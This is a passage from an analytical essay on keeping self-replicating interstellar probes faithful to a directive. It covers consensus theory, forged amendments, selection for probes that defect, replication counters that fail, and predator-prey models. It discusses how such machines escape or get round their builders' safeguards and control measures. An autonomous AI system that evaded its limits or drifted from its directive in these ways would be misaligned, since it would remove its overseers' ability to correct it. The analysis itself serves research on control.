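Signatures remove the bound, so agreement is possible with any number of faulty members. If A signs two different orders, B and C can exchange them and see that A signed both. They then apply the same fallback rule, such as "if the orders conflict, leave". Even with signatures, a message may have to pass through a chain of *f* + 1 transmissions before everyone can be sure of having heard the same things. To tolerate ten faulty members spread across the galaxy, the probes might wait for eleven crossings, or 1.1 million years. Without signatures,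 a group of 31 might also have to send up to two quadrillion messages, although they could combine many of them.

According to Lamport and colleagues, these methods require that every message arrive intact and that receivers know who sent it and can detect when one is missing. Between stars, error-correcting codes can protect the text, and signatures can identify the sender. Destroyed relays and badly aimed antennas will still lose some messages. Without signatures, the group has to count each broken link as another faulty member.

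Detecting a missing message is harder. The receiver has to know the longest time a message could take, and its clock must roughly agree with the sender's. The distance between two probes determines how long a signal travels, and knowing that time also helps them set their clocks by exchanging signals. But a probe may take centuries to reply because it is short of power or rebuilding its transmitter. The builders would have to set a deadline and treat any probe that misses it as faulty.

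The bound also applies to a fixed number of members, but probes reproduce. In a group of four probes, the other three can outvote one defector. If that defector builds ten offspring that share its fault and the others build none, eleven of the fourteen probes are faulty. If probes decide by vote, the rules on who may vote have to be set before defectors start to multiply.

### Telling a dead probe from a slow one

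Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no fixed procedure can guarantee a group decision when messages have no delivery deadline and one member may stop without warning. This holds even if every message eventually arrives intact and nobody lies.

The proof starts with one set of initial preferences that leads the probes to mine and another that leads them to leave, then changes one probe's preference at a time until the first set becomes the second. If preferences always determined the outcome, one of these changes would have to flip it. But the probe whose preference changed might have stopped before sending anything, and then the others would have the same information in both cases and would have to decide the same way. So at least one set of preferences leaves the outcome open at the start. Fischer and colleagues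 then show that some order of delivering the messages keeps it open forever, even though every message gets through.

Their theorem assumes that messages and computations can take any length of time, that members have no synchronised clocks, and that they can't detect when another member has stopped. The last assumption fits probes well, since a probe busy with repairs looks the same from ten light years away as one that has stopped. The first does not hold if the builders set a deadline that working probes can always meet. Gilbert and Lynch (2012), in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, note that with reliable deadlines and clocks, a group can agree in *f* + 1 rounds even if *f* members stop. In a region 50 light years across, a group that might lose two members would need three rounds, or about 150 years plus the time the probes take to reply. A factory that runs for a thousand years could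 still use an agreement reached that slowly.

Fischer and colleagues suggest another compromise, requiring a decision only with probability 1, which allows members to use random choices. A group can also agree if communication is unreliable at first but eventually settles down, as long as fewer than half its members stop. Probes could also accept some disagreement. Gilbert and Lynch describe a result showing that a group can limit itself to *k* different answers, without any deadlines, if at most *k* − 1 members stop. To tolerate ten silent probes, the population would have to accept up to eleven versions of a directive instead of one, which is still better than having millions.

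### Acting before the news arrives

Instead of voting, the probes could follow the latest version from home, but they would need to know which version is the latest. The CAP theorem, which the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed in 2000, concerns a value that several computers store and any of them can change. When some of the computers can't communicate, the system can't guarantee both that every answer is correct and that every question gets an answer.

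The proof involves two computers that have lost contact. One has received a new value, and the other is asked about it. The second computer would have received the same messages whatever the new value was, so it must either guess or wait. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) notes that engineers knew of this trade-off in the 1970s, and that a system that behaves as if it had a single copy of its data may have to delay work until contact returns.

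The theorem assumes that messages can be lost or delayed without limit, whereas a message from home normally reaches a distant probe on schedule. The probe still faces the same choice while an amendment is on its way. A probe 10,000 light years from home always has a version of the directive that is at least 10,000 years old. Waiting doesn't help, because by the time the next amendment arrives, home may have sent another.

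Home could instead date each amendment to take effect 100,000 years after it is sent, by which time every probe in the galaxy should have received it. All the probes would then switch at the same time, provided their clocks agreed and every message arrived. Until then, they would all keep making the mistake the amendment was meant to correct.

Gilbert and Lynch point out that the theorem doesn't apply to a service that always gives the same answer, such as the first hundred decimal places of pi, because the computers have nothing to coordinate. A fixed directive is similar, because each probe can rely on its own copy being current. An amendable directive is like a value that somebody can overwrite, so the theorem applies to it.

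### Whether to allow amendments

The case for allowing amendments is that the builders will make mistakes. For example, an amendment that broadened too narrow a definition of life could save most of the galaxy's methane lakes. But a probe that accepts amendments must be able to recognise genuine ones for as long as the mission lasts, and anyone who can forge one can rewrite the directive for the whole population.

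A digital signature is the obvious way to test whether a message is genuine. Lamport and colleagues observe that any signature could be forged, since it is only a piece of data, but designers can make a lucky guess as unlikely as they wish. Intelligent forgers, who also concern them, are harder to guard against over 100,000 years. If the chance that someone steals the secret key or breaks the signature scheme is 0.1% per century, the chance that it happens at least once in that time is 63%. Requiring signatures from five of seven keys kept in different places would make theft much harder, but a mathematical discovery that broke the scheme would compromise all seven.

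If the home civilization learns that a thief has the key, it can send out a new one, but the warning travels no faster than the thief's message, so a thief who transmits from closer to the probes will reach them first. Even without the key, someone could record a genuine amendment that was later withdrawn and send it again. Each amendment therefore needs a serial number, and probes have to reject any amendment whose number is not higher than the last one they accepted. If the home civilization loses the key or dies out, the directive becomes fixed, whether or not anyone intended that.

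The builders could limit the danger by setting the power to amend to expire. At the same 0.1% risk per century, the chance of a break-in during a 5,000-year window is about 5%. But probes that hop 5 light years and stop for 1,000 years would get only about 25 light years from home in that time. They would have explored a few hundred stars and might not yet have found a lake.

Even without a thief, amendments can conflict. Suppose the builders authorise two sources, 50,000 light years apart, so that the loss of one doesn't end the power to amend. Each finds a different flaw and sends out its own version of amendment 7. If probes obey whichever version arrives first, the population splits along a surface midway between the two sources. If the first source always takes priority, probes near the second will follow the wrong version for up to 50,000 years before they have to reverse it, and they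 may have mined thousands of moons by then. A single source avoids the conflict, but if it is lost, the directive can no longer be amended.

For directives that are prohibitions, a better arrangement is to allow amendments that add to the list of protected things but none that remove from it. If one source protects methane films and the other protects silicon crystals, a probe that receives both amendments protects both, whatever order they arrive in. A thief could then stop the mission by adding every rock to the list, but couldn't authorise a probe to dig up a living world. The drawback is that nobody can undo an excessive prohibition. The arrangement also does little to protect a directive to map the galaxy, because a thief could ruin the map by forbidding the probes to travel.

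Forethought describes a similar middle course for institutions in general, suggesting that it may be good for them to resist every change except those from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. For probes, however, an endorsed source has to stay trustworthy for as long as the probes accept changes from it. Values at home may also change over 100,000 years, and a genuine amendment would then pass that change on to every probe.

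### Rulings from the centre and judgements on the spot

Many difficulties require only a decision about how the existing directive applies, not a new directive. Forethought compares two ways of checking that AI systems stay faithful to a complex goal. Either each checker interprets the goal for itself, or a central source interprets it and the checkers verify that the systems intend to follow its rulings. Forethought tentatively prefers the central source where distance permits, because the institution can put far more effort into one interpretation than into each of millions, and a system that is unsure what the goal requires can ask. If every part of the institution held its own version of the goal, the versions might also diverge and lead to conflict.

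Asking an interpreter for a ruling is practical over short distances. A probe 20 light years away gets an answer about its methane lake in 40 years and can survey another moon meanwhile, but a probe 30,000 light years away waits 60,000 years. If no probe should wait more than a century, each interpreter can serve a region 50 light years in radius, which near the sun contains about 2,000 stars. Covering the galaxy at that density would take about 50 million interpreters.

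They would then face the same problem as the probes, because each would hear different cases and build up its own rulings. A film ruled alive in one region might be ruled to be ore in the next. Forethought suggests having several interpretive sources that settle their disagreements before anyone relies on the result. Neighbouring regions could do that in a few centuries, but the whole galaxy would need at least 100,000 years for each question.

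Probes could sort decisions by whether they can be undone, much as Gilbert and Lynch describe engineers dividing a large system into parts that make different trade-offs. A probe could choose its own drilling methods and consult an interpreter only before mining something that might be alive. For smaller questions, it could predict the ruling, act on the prediction and check the prediction when the answer came.

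Local judgement also limits the damage from a bad interpretation. If one regional interpreter wrongly decides that the films are lifeless, its mistake destroys the films around 2,000 stars. If a single interpreter at home makes the same mistake for all the probes, every faithful probe that receives the ruling will start to dig.

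## Does competition favour probes that neglect the directive?

A wrong ruling about the methane films stays in one region unless it also makes the probes there spread faster, for example by letting them mine sooner. If it does, natural selection favours it. Selection requires only that probes differ, that their offspring inherit the difference, and that the difference affects how fast a lineage spreads.

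Selection needs variation, so it cannot favour neglect of the directive if every probe stores the same directive and applies it in the same way. *The fundamental units, processes and patterns of evolution* describes evolution as a "necessary consequence of error-prone replication", and error-correcting codes can make errors in the stored text extremely rare. But learning and redesign also create variation. For example, a probe that has come to count fewer things as alive is a variant even if its copy of the directive contains no errors.

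Resetting each offspring to the original software stops it from inheriting what its parent learned, though it may still inherit worse instruments or a redesigned body. Many departures from the directive, such as sending a map home in the wrong format, do not affect how fast a probe spreads. Selection can also favour probes that follow the directive, since a probe that mistakes every rock for life leaves no offspring.

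Whether competition favours probes that neglect the directive depends largely on how much time and material obeying it takes. The evidence comes from arithmetic, an economic model, and experiments on replicating molecules, computer programs and animals.

### Copies that lose what they don't need

In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) let a virus's RNA, the molecule that carries its genes, evolve in a test tube with raw materials and the enzyme that copies it. After each round of copying they moved a sample to a fresh tube, 74 times in all according to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*. The RNA's three genes were of no use in the tube, and shorter molecules took less time to copy. By the end all three genes had gone. The RNA had kept the sequence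 that the enzyme recognises, because molecules without it could not be copied.

The final RNA multiplied 15 times as fast as its ancestor, according to the review *Protein engineering*. Reviews give different figures for how much it shrank. *Viruses and Evolution* reports a fall from 4,217 nucleotides to 218, while *In vivo, in vitro and in silico* reports a fall from 3,300 to 470 for one such molecule.

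A probe's directive resembles the genes the RNA lost, because copying can go on without it. But the RNA had no error correction, and as *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out, it didn't copy itself, since the experimenters supplied the enzyme. A probe, by contrast, has to keep the descriptions of its mines, refineries and computers. It would also gain almost nothing by deleting the directive, which takes up little memory, but it would gain by keeping the text and ignoring it.

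That limits what the builders can learn from the sequence that the RNA kept. They can make copying depend on the directive, for example by using the checksum as an activation key, so that a lineage that loses the text dies out. But a probe with a perfect copy of the text can pass the check and still skip the search for life.

The biologist Thomas Ray saw something similar in computer programs. In his simulation, Tierra, short programs copy themselves and compete for a computer's memory and processing time. The ancestor had 80 instructions. According to *Messenger*, a University of Delaware magazine, the smallest descendant had 22 and reproduced almost six times as fast. Ray (1995) explains that 48 of the ancestor's instructions only marked places in the program, which left plenty to cut.

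Programs that Ray had not designed also appeared. Parasites copied themselves by running their neighbours' instructions. Hosts that were immune to the parasites then appeared, along with hyper-parasites that took processing time from the parasites.

Tierra is more like the probes than the RNA is, because each original program was a stored text that included its own copier. But Ray had the computer introduce errors on purpose, while a probe's builders would do all they could to prevent them. His programs also shared one memory, while probes would be light years apart, so living off a neighbour would be much harder.

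### What a 1% advantage amounts to

If a variant leaves 1% more offspring per generation than a faithful probe, the ratio of variants to faithful probes grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. After 23 generations it has grown by a factor of 1.26, and after 20,000 by about e^199, or 10^86, if nothing limits growth. The table also gives results for larger advantages.

| Extra offspring per generation | After 3 generations | After 23 generations | After 20,000 generations |
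|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03 | 1.26 | 10^86 |
| 10% | 1.33 | 9 | 10^828 |
| 100% | 8 | 8.4 million | 10^6,021 |

If one probe in a thousand starts as a variant with a 1% advantage per generation, about one in 800 is a variant after 23 generations, which hardly matters. A plan with few generations therefore protects well against small advantages, but it gives no protection against a probe that ignores its limit of three offspring and makes six. If its descendants do the same, their number doubles each generation relative to probes that keep the limit, which is a factor of more than eight million after 23 generations.

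The figures for 20,000 generations can't describe a real population, since the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. The variants would run out of stars long before they ran out of atoms. A factory surrounded by occupied systems leaves no offspring, however fast it works, so only probes near the wave front can benefit from faster growth. Biologists see the same limit in animals. *Spatial ecology of the invasive Asian common toad in Madagascar* notes that a species' spread may turn from exponential to linear when it can't travel far.

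On a front that grows only at its edge, an advantage has to show up as speed. Suppose a variant appears at one point on the front and advances 1% faster than its neighbours. It pulls slightly ahead and then spreads sideways into the empty space in front of them. While the front advances a distance *h*, the variant can cover 1.01*h* in any direction. By Pythagoras, it therefore holds the front for a distance of

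√(1.01² − 1) × *h*, or about 0.14*h*,

on each side of its starting point.

If the front is a circle spreading across a flat galaxy, the faithful probes keep spreading too, and the share held by a variant with a 1% advantage depends on when it appears. A variant that arises at the first hop, 5 light years out, would hold about 42% of the front when the front was 50,000 light years from home. One that arises halfway, at 25,000 light years, would hold only about 3%.

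### Hanson's frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked what a front would look like after selection had acted on it for a very long time. In his model, seeds land at oases, which are stars or other concentrations of resources. Each seed grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. An empty oasis belongs to whoever gets there first. Hanson doubts that anyone could enforce property rights against seeds moving at a substantial fraction of light speed.

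He also assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, and that each colony is free to act on its own. He assumes that technology has stopped improving, that oases are all alike, and that seeds fly much farther than the distance between neighbouring oases. Each colony chooses how long to grow before launching seeds, how far and how fast to send them, and how tough to make them.

Waiting gives a colony more resources, but it delays the next generation. If a colony has resources *R* after paying for its launch equipment, each seed costs *C*, and *A* seeds must set out for one to survive the flight, then the expected number of successful offspring in empty space is

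*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*).

The lineage's speed is the length of one flight divided by the time from one landing to the next. Hanson argues that the colonists at the leading edge will be those who advance as fast as possible while keeping *G* at 1 or more.

Suppose, for example, that a colony can launch 8 seeds after 300 years or 16 after 400, and that one seed in eight survives a flight of ten light years. A colony that waits 400 years has two successful offspring on average, and one that waits 300 years has only one. But the lineage that waits 300 years gains a century in every generation, so it reaches the empty oases first. A colony that launched after 200 years would have only 4 seeds and an average of half a successful offspring, so its lineage would die out. The front therefore ends up with colonies that each have, on average, only one seed that survives to found another colony, which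 is Hanson's first result.

A century-long survey would be a serious handicap. If each flight takes 20 years, a lineage that launches new probes 300 years after arrival takes 320 years per generation, while one that surveys first takes 420. The lineage that skips the survey therefore advances 31% faster.

Other results describe how single-minded these colonists would be. If seeds face a constant risk per light year, halving that risk turns a survival rate of one in a trillion into one in a million. A million of the tougher seeds are then worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones, so colonists would devote enormous resources to making seeds tougher. Colonists who fall behind stay longer at each oasis, leave more offspring and keep falling farther back, but they still put everything into catching up. Hanson compares the front to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning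 trunks.

The model applies only to a population that selection can act on. In a later, plainer account, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson says this requires colonists' personalities to vary enough, persist well enough from parent to offspring, and compete for enough generations. He gives at least a 5% chance that his whole set of assumptions fits at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

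Hanson also describes the opposite case, in which a strong central government keeps all the colonists nearly identical and each colonist stops its neighbours and descendants from deviating. Colonisation would then be slow if the standard personality preferred it that way. A directive that every probe applied in the same way would have much the same effect. Hanson's argument therefore shows what would happen once enough variants had stopped following a directive, but not that a directive must fail.

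The danger is greatest once growth in the home system slows, because nobody can then catch a fast group that has a head start. While the home system is still growing and innovating quickly, Hanson expects later, richer expeditions to be able to overrun any deviants. His analysis does not cover direct launch to every destination, because he assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light years in one flight.

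### Animals on a moving front

In 1935 people released cane toads in northeastern Queensland to control insect pests. The toads advanced by 1 to 15 kilometres a year over the following decades, and later by 55 to 60 kilometres a year, according to *Constructing an Invasion Machine*. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* (Shine, Alford and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads. Across tropical Australia, the distance a toad covered in a day rose from about 20 metres to 200.

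The main cause is what biologists call spatial sorting. Only the toads that travel farthest reach the front, where they breed with one another. Toads bred in captivity inherit their parents' tendency to travel. Whether toads speed up also depends on the habitat ahead of them. Toads in Hawai'i did not speed up, probably because they had little empty habitat to move into. Neither did toads spreading south into the colder parts of eastern Australia.

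Shine and colleagues also found that the first change was small. Before the toads began to travel farther each night, they had mostly stopped returning to the same shelter. Toads everywhere can change shelters, but those at the front came to do so almost all the time. Probes could change in the same way. If the directive allows a probe to skip the survey in an emergency, a lineage could skip every survey by treating every arrival as an emergency, without needing any new ability.

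Like Hanson's colonists, the toads have an open front and inherited differences in speed. But they have no error-correcting codes, and mating combines useful traits from two parents, whereas a probe has only one parent.

Field studies can't easily separate evolution from the effects of climate and terrain, so two groups studied spreading populations in the laboratory. In *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, Ochocki and Miller (2017) let bean beetles spread along a line of connected dishes, each holding seven black-eyed peas. In nine populations, the beetles bred in whichever dish they had reached. In nine others, the researchers shuffled the beetles among the dishes before they bred, keeping the number in each dish the same, so good travellers were no more likely than other beetles to breed at the front.

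After ten generations, the unshuffled beetle populations had spread 8.9% farther on average than the shuffled ones. Their speeds also varied 41 times as much from one population to another, and the two slowest populations were unshuffled. Ochocki and Miller suspect this variation came from luck, because one or two beetles often founded the leading colony and whatever genes they carried then travelled with the front.

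*Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions* (Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne, 2017) describes a similar experiment with flour beetles in 60 lines of boxes. Over eight generations, evolution made the unshuffled populations spread 6% faster. Beetles from the front travelled better than beetles from the core, but their populations grew 9.9% more slowly than the shuffled ones. Harmful traits can therefore spread with the front. *Anomalous invasion dynamics due to dispersal polymorphism and dispersal–reproduction trade-offs* adds that when travelling well uses up resources for breeding, better travellers don't necessarily make the whole population spread faster.

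Eight or ten generations is fewer than the 23 in the plan with three offspring per probe, so a short mission doesn't rule out selection. But the beetles began with a lot of variation, because Ochocki and Miller had mixed ten inbred lines from different parts of the world. They attribute the change to sorting among these existing differences, not to new mutations. Probes with identical software would start with almost no variation for selection to act on.

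The beetles also mate, so probes are more like the plants in another experiment that Ochocki and Miller discuss, which reproduced without mixing genes. Those plants also spread faster when evolution could act, but their populations' speeds became more alike, whereas the beetles' speeds became more varied. This was probably because the fastest line of plants took over each front. Unlike the probes, though, the plants started out genetically varied, as the beetles did.

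### Can faithful probes keep up?

Even if defectors appear, faithful probes may be able to match their speed. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi credits the researcher Carl Shulman with an early argument for this, from 2012. Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the stars with rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible.

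Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would do almost as well as the Locusts. They could behave like Locusts until they had claimed the most distant galaxies within reach, and only then turn to making lives worth living. A probe carries so much software and technical data that the extra instruction might add a billionth to its storage and slow it by a trillionth. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Collisions with dust and uneven distances between stars would affect the race far more than this delay.

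In an endless universe, even that lag would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians, but cosmic expansion limits how far either can travel. By the geometry above, a Locust variant a trillionth faster would spread only about 14,000 light years to each side while a flat front advanced 10 billion light years.

The argument is strong for goals that can wait, but it doesn't work for a prohibition, because a probe can't dig up a living world now and leave it untouched later. It also doesn't work for a survey that has to come before the digging.

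The delay such a directive causes depends mainly on the number of stops. If probes take 1,006 years to make each 5-light-year hop and spend another century surveying, a variant that skips the survey moves about 10% faster. If that variant arose at the first hop, it would take over the whole front by the time the front was about 5,000 light years from home. On a route with only three stops, the surveys would add 300 years to a journey of more than 100,000 years, a delay of less than 0.3%.

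The builders could shorten the delay further by having each probe survey for life while it builds its first robots, or send small scouts ahead. Then only the probes that found life would lose time. The directive would be safest if obeying it took no longer than ignoring it, although no one knows how quickly a probe could recognise unfamiliar life.

Another drawback of postponing a goal is that the instruction to stop racing has no effect on a probe's behaviour while the race lasts. A probe that lost this instruction would spread no faster than the others, so selection would neither increase its share nor remove it. Spiegelman's RNA lost genes it didn't need. Error-correcting codes could protect the unused instruction, but the probe would still have to interpret it as its builders did.

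The Locusts might also use more resources to win. Close to the speed of light, though, a small gain in speed takes a lot of energy. A probe's energy of motion is about six times the energy contained in its mass at 0.99 of light speed, and about 21 times at 0.999, so more than tripling the energy makes the probe less than 1% faster. Sending more probes may be a better use of that energy.

In a simple economic model of such contests, two fleets compete for a galaxy worth *V*, and each wins a share in proportion to the resources it commits. If one commits *a* and the other *b*, the first gains *Va*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*. When both choose their best response, each commits *V*/4, so they split the galaxy evenly but use up half its value. The Eudaimonians would then win as much territory as the Locusts but lose much of what they wanted it for.

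Shulman accepts that the Eudaimonians would burn resources early on, when doing so could secure many more stars. He expects them to stop as the empty stars run out, because little would be left to win. How much of the resources the race consumes depends on how many extra stars each additional unit of energy can secure, and neither Hanson's model nor Shulman's argument gives a figure for this.

### When defenders have the advantage

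Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they won the fights over territory. But a probe that has already claimed its star may be able to stop competing.

He names three things that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If competition is sure to decide the outcome when all three are missing, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are missing. Suppose there is an 80% chance of no world government, a 50% chance of no strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 50% chance of no strong defensive advantage if there is neither. The chance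 of an evolutionary future is then at least 20%.

Communication delay prevents probes from having anything like a government beyond a small region. Strong coordination would therefore have to come from the shared directive, which can't help against probes that have stopped following it. The remaining option is defence, which would let each probe ignore its competitors without losing its star to them.

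Assadi gives the people of the Andaman Islands as a possible precedent. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers across the continents, but for a long time they couldn't reach the more remote islands, and some Andamanese still live by hunting and gathering. Space could offer similar protection, since the expansion of the universe will eventually cut groups of galaxies off from one another. Colonists might compete hard until then and afterwards live as they liked.

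He doubts that anyone can count on this. It isn't clear whether future technology will favour defence, and even if it does, people may be unwilling to give up benefits now for a distant future. Probes could be more patient, provided they still interpreted the directive the same way at the end of the wait.

Hanson is more confident about defence. He assumes that a colony with some time to develop can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need, because most seeds die on the way. Weapons fired from a distance might destroy a colony, but they wouldn't give the attacker its resources.

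His conclusion from this is more hopeful for the directive than his wildfire scenario. If leading colonists leave a few settlers behind at some oases, those settlers can develop their star and then fill the abandoned ones nearby. Leaving them takes very little from the front, so selection acts only weakly against it. The future of most of the galaxy would then depend on the instructions the colonists gave these settlers, not on what made the colonists fast.

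The outcome at each star therefore depends on which probe arrives first. A faithful probe that settled first could protect the system's methane lakes for as long as its defences held. If a defector settled first, it would have the same advantage, and a faithful probe that arrived a century later would find the excavators already running and have no easy way to stop them.

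## Can faithful probes contain those that defect?

A defector is easiest to stop before it builds anything, so engineers have focused on limits inside each probe. Other researchers have modelled what happens if those limits fail and some probes start to prey on the rest. The evidence consists of design proposals, population models and arithmetic. The models leave out deliberate policing, so the evidence on policing is little more than arithmetic.

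### A counter that runs out

Most human cells can divide only about 50 times. Their chromosomes end in telomeres, stretches of repeated DNA that shorten with each division, and a cell whose telomeres are too short stops dividing. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery proposes a mechanical version. Each machine has a tail of blank memory cells. Before each round of copying, the machine physically removes one cell from its tail, then builds offspring with tails of the same reduced length. A machine with no tail left can't copy itself.

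If every machine survives and builds two offspring each round, the population triples every round. A tail of *n* cells therefore allows at most 3^*n* machines, which is about 1.6 million for 13 cells and 94 billion for 23.

The counter also limits the harm a defector can do, as long as the defector's own counter still works. With 23 cells, two thirds of all the machines come from the last round and have no tail left, so a defector among them leaves no descendants. A defector from the first round could found a third of the population, but very few machines are that old. Even if every descendant inherits the fault, a new defector leads to about 15 defectors on average, including itself. At one failure per billion replications, about 1,400 of the 94 billion probes would be defectors.

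The weak point is the number of offspring. If a machine built only one per round, the tail would be enough. To build two with equal tails, it needs a second counter, such as a toggle switch, to mark the end of each round. If the switch sticks, the machine keeps building in the same round and never has to cut its tail again. Suppose a machine with five cells left in its tail has this fault, its descendants inherit it, and each builds 100 offspring. The fifth generation alone would have ten billion members, whereas a sound machine with five cells would lead to a total of 243.

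Ellery compares this to cancer, in which cells escape their limit on division, usually by making an enzyme that rebuilds the telomeres. He concludes that "counting mechanisms are vulnerable to cancerous runaway" and adds another safeguard, a computer virus stored in the machine's memory. If the machine starts a third offspring in one round, the virus rewrites its neural networks so that they output only their own connection strengths and can do nothing useful. Setting the connections to zero would be simpler, but metal whiskers might grow across the gaps and reconnect the circuits. The virus could also fail, and a parent that redesigns its offspring might leave it out.

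### What the other safeguards cost

Ellery and Eiben took the idea of layered protection for their lunar machine from the Royal Navy, which defends ships from air attack with several systems that work at different ranges. The table lists their six safeguards, with notes in the last column on how each would work for a probe.

| Safeguard | How it works on the Moon | For a probe between stars |
|---|---|---|
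| Central manufacture | One factory builds all the machines | Gives up most of the benefit of self-replication |
| Salt | Earth can withhold sodium and chlorine | Supplies would take years to arrive |
| Metals | A lunar depot can withhold tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium | The probe must find its own metals |
| Fixed neural weights | The machine can't learn | Possible, but the probe can't adapt |
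| No transmitters | Machines can receive messages but can't pool their computing power | Possible, but probes can't warn or check one another |
| Error-correcting codes | The stored description stays the same | Possible |

Ellery and Eiben rejected central manufacture as impractical even on the Moon. Ellery had expected only the codes to suit an interstellar probe, but by 2025 he was proposing several layers of codes together with a limit on the number of generations. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) similarly argues that the danger of uncontrolled replication is a reason to limit replication or send probes that can't reproduce, but not necessarily to stay at home.

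Fixed weights and silent radios would protect the directive by preventing some defections, but they would also remove the builders' means of correcting the rest. A probe that can't learn is stuck with its builders' drilling methods and their definition of life. A probe that can't transmit may hear an amendment from home but can't relay it, so the amendment reaches only as far as the home transmitter does. It also can't report a neighbour that has started digging up living worlds.

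Ellery and Eiben considered allowing limited learning and evolution, but doubted that designers could keep full control of it. They warned that "partial control is more dangerous than no control" because it creates an illusion of safety. This is a problem for probes, since a machine that has to mine an unfamiliar moon needs some ability to learn.

They also mention that some self-replicating programs in Avida, a simulation of digital evolution, can't evolve because every possible mutation stops them from reproducing. If engineers could give a probe's description the same property, no mutant would have descendants. This would not prevent changes that come from learning.

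### Is a galaxy of probes safer than a human body?

Wiley argues that the risk of runaway replication is small by comparing it with cancer. A human body goes through about 10^16 cell divisions in a lifetime, yet many people never develop a malignant tumour. Filling the galaxy takes about 10^11 replications, a hundred thousand times fewer. He concludes that, even without better engineering, the probes' risk should be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer. Cancer causes around 30% of deaths in developed countries, so on this reasoning the risk for the whole mission would be about three in a million.

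This assumes that copying a probe is as safe as dividing a cell. Cancer figures imply roughly one fatal case per 3 × 10^16 divisions, and nothing suggests that a factory assembling a spacecraft from rock would do as well. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* rejects the comparison because a probe probably has many parts that each correspond to a cell, as well as complex software. If each probe had a million such parts, the mission would have 10^17 chances to fail, ten times the number of cell divisions in a human lifetime. With a 30% risk per lifetime of divisions, the chance of avoiding every fatal failure would be 0.7^10, or about 3%.

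Even among animals, the number of cell divisions is a poor guide to cancer risk. Within a species, larger and longer-lived individuals get more cancer, but larger species don't get more than smaller ones. Biologists call this Peto's paradox. It gives Wiley some support, because it suggests that good defences can make up for a huge number of cells. But it also means we can't estimate the risk from the number of replications unless we know how good the probes' defences are.

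An undetected failure would also do more harm among probes than in a human body. Neighbouring cells and the immune system may destroy a cancer cell, and if they fail, the tumour dies with the patient. A lineage of defecting probes is light years from the nearest faithful ones and can outlive the star where it began. Even if the two failure rates were equal, one failure could harm a far larger share of the probe population than the share of humanity lost when one patient dies.

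Wiley also expects probes to be at least as intelligent as people, and therefore able to recognise badly abnormal offspring. This should help when a sound parent builds a damaged probe. But if the parent has drifted, offspring that share its mistake will look normal to it.

### Can predators catch their prey?

Some defectors might attack other probes. Chyba and Hand (2005), in *Astrobiology*, asked why evolving self-replicating machines would not prey on one another, as animals do. Predators would slow the population's growth and its spread through the galaxy. Chyba and Hand thought it would be hard to choose the parameters for a model of this predation with any confidence.

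Wiley replies that predators couldn't catch an expanding front. One probe can hardly chase another between stars, so they can meet only in solar systems. Predators and prey both travel at top speed and must stop to reproduce. A predator that stopped less often might overtake some of its prey in one direction, but the rest would keep spreading in other directions.

He accepts that predators could block the way. If they appear on the eastern side of the front, faithful probes may never reach the region beyond them, which he calls a predator shadow. If they appear at enough places around the front, they can enclose the whole population.

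Predators may spread through the stars behind the front even when the front itself escapes them. Suppose they appear on the front 5,000 light years from home, meet no resistance, and spread in every direction as fast as the front does. By the time the front is 50,000 light years out, they will occupy a circle 45,000 light years in radius, which is 81% of the explored area of a flat galaxy. A probe that keeps moving outward may never meet them, but one that guards a methane lake can't outrun them because it has to stay where it is.

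Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated predators and prey on a network of 500 stars. He thought dismantling another probe would probably take less energy than starting from raw material. His simulation uses the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how populations of predators and prey affect each other. If *R* is the number of prey at a star and *P* the number of predators, both in thousands, then without travel between stars

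d*R*/d*t* = *bR*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *aRP*

d*P*/d*t* = *cRP* − *mP*.

Here *b* is the growth rate of the prey, *K* the number of prey the star can support, *a* the rate at which predators destroy them, *c* the predators' growth from eating them, and *m* the predators' death rate. Forgan measured time in millions of years and set *b* at 0.6, *a* at 1.333, and *c* and *m* at 1.

With no limit on the prey, the two populations at a single star rise and fall in cycles of 8.6 million years. The prey multiply, the predators eat them and multiply until prey run short, most of the predators die, and the prey recover. When Forgan limited the prey by setting *K* at 20, the cycles faded and both populations became stable.

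In a network of identical stars, the populations also settled, though this took 200 to 400 million years when few probes travelled. When the prey's growth rate varied from star to star, the cycles continued, with a main period of 8.77 million years. When the number of prey a star could support varied, the total kept fluctuating without a clear period.

Large numbers of prey survived in every version, so Forgan concluded that predation doesn't explain why astronomers have seen no probes. The number lost matters for the directive. Setting both equations to zero gives the steady state, *R* = *m*/*c* = 1 and *P* ≈ 0.43, or 1,000 prey and about 430 predators at a star that could support 20,000 prey. Predation keeps the faithful population 95% below that limit, and nearly a third of the remaining machines are defectors.

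### Predators that can also mine

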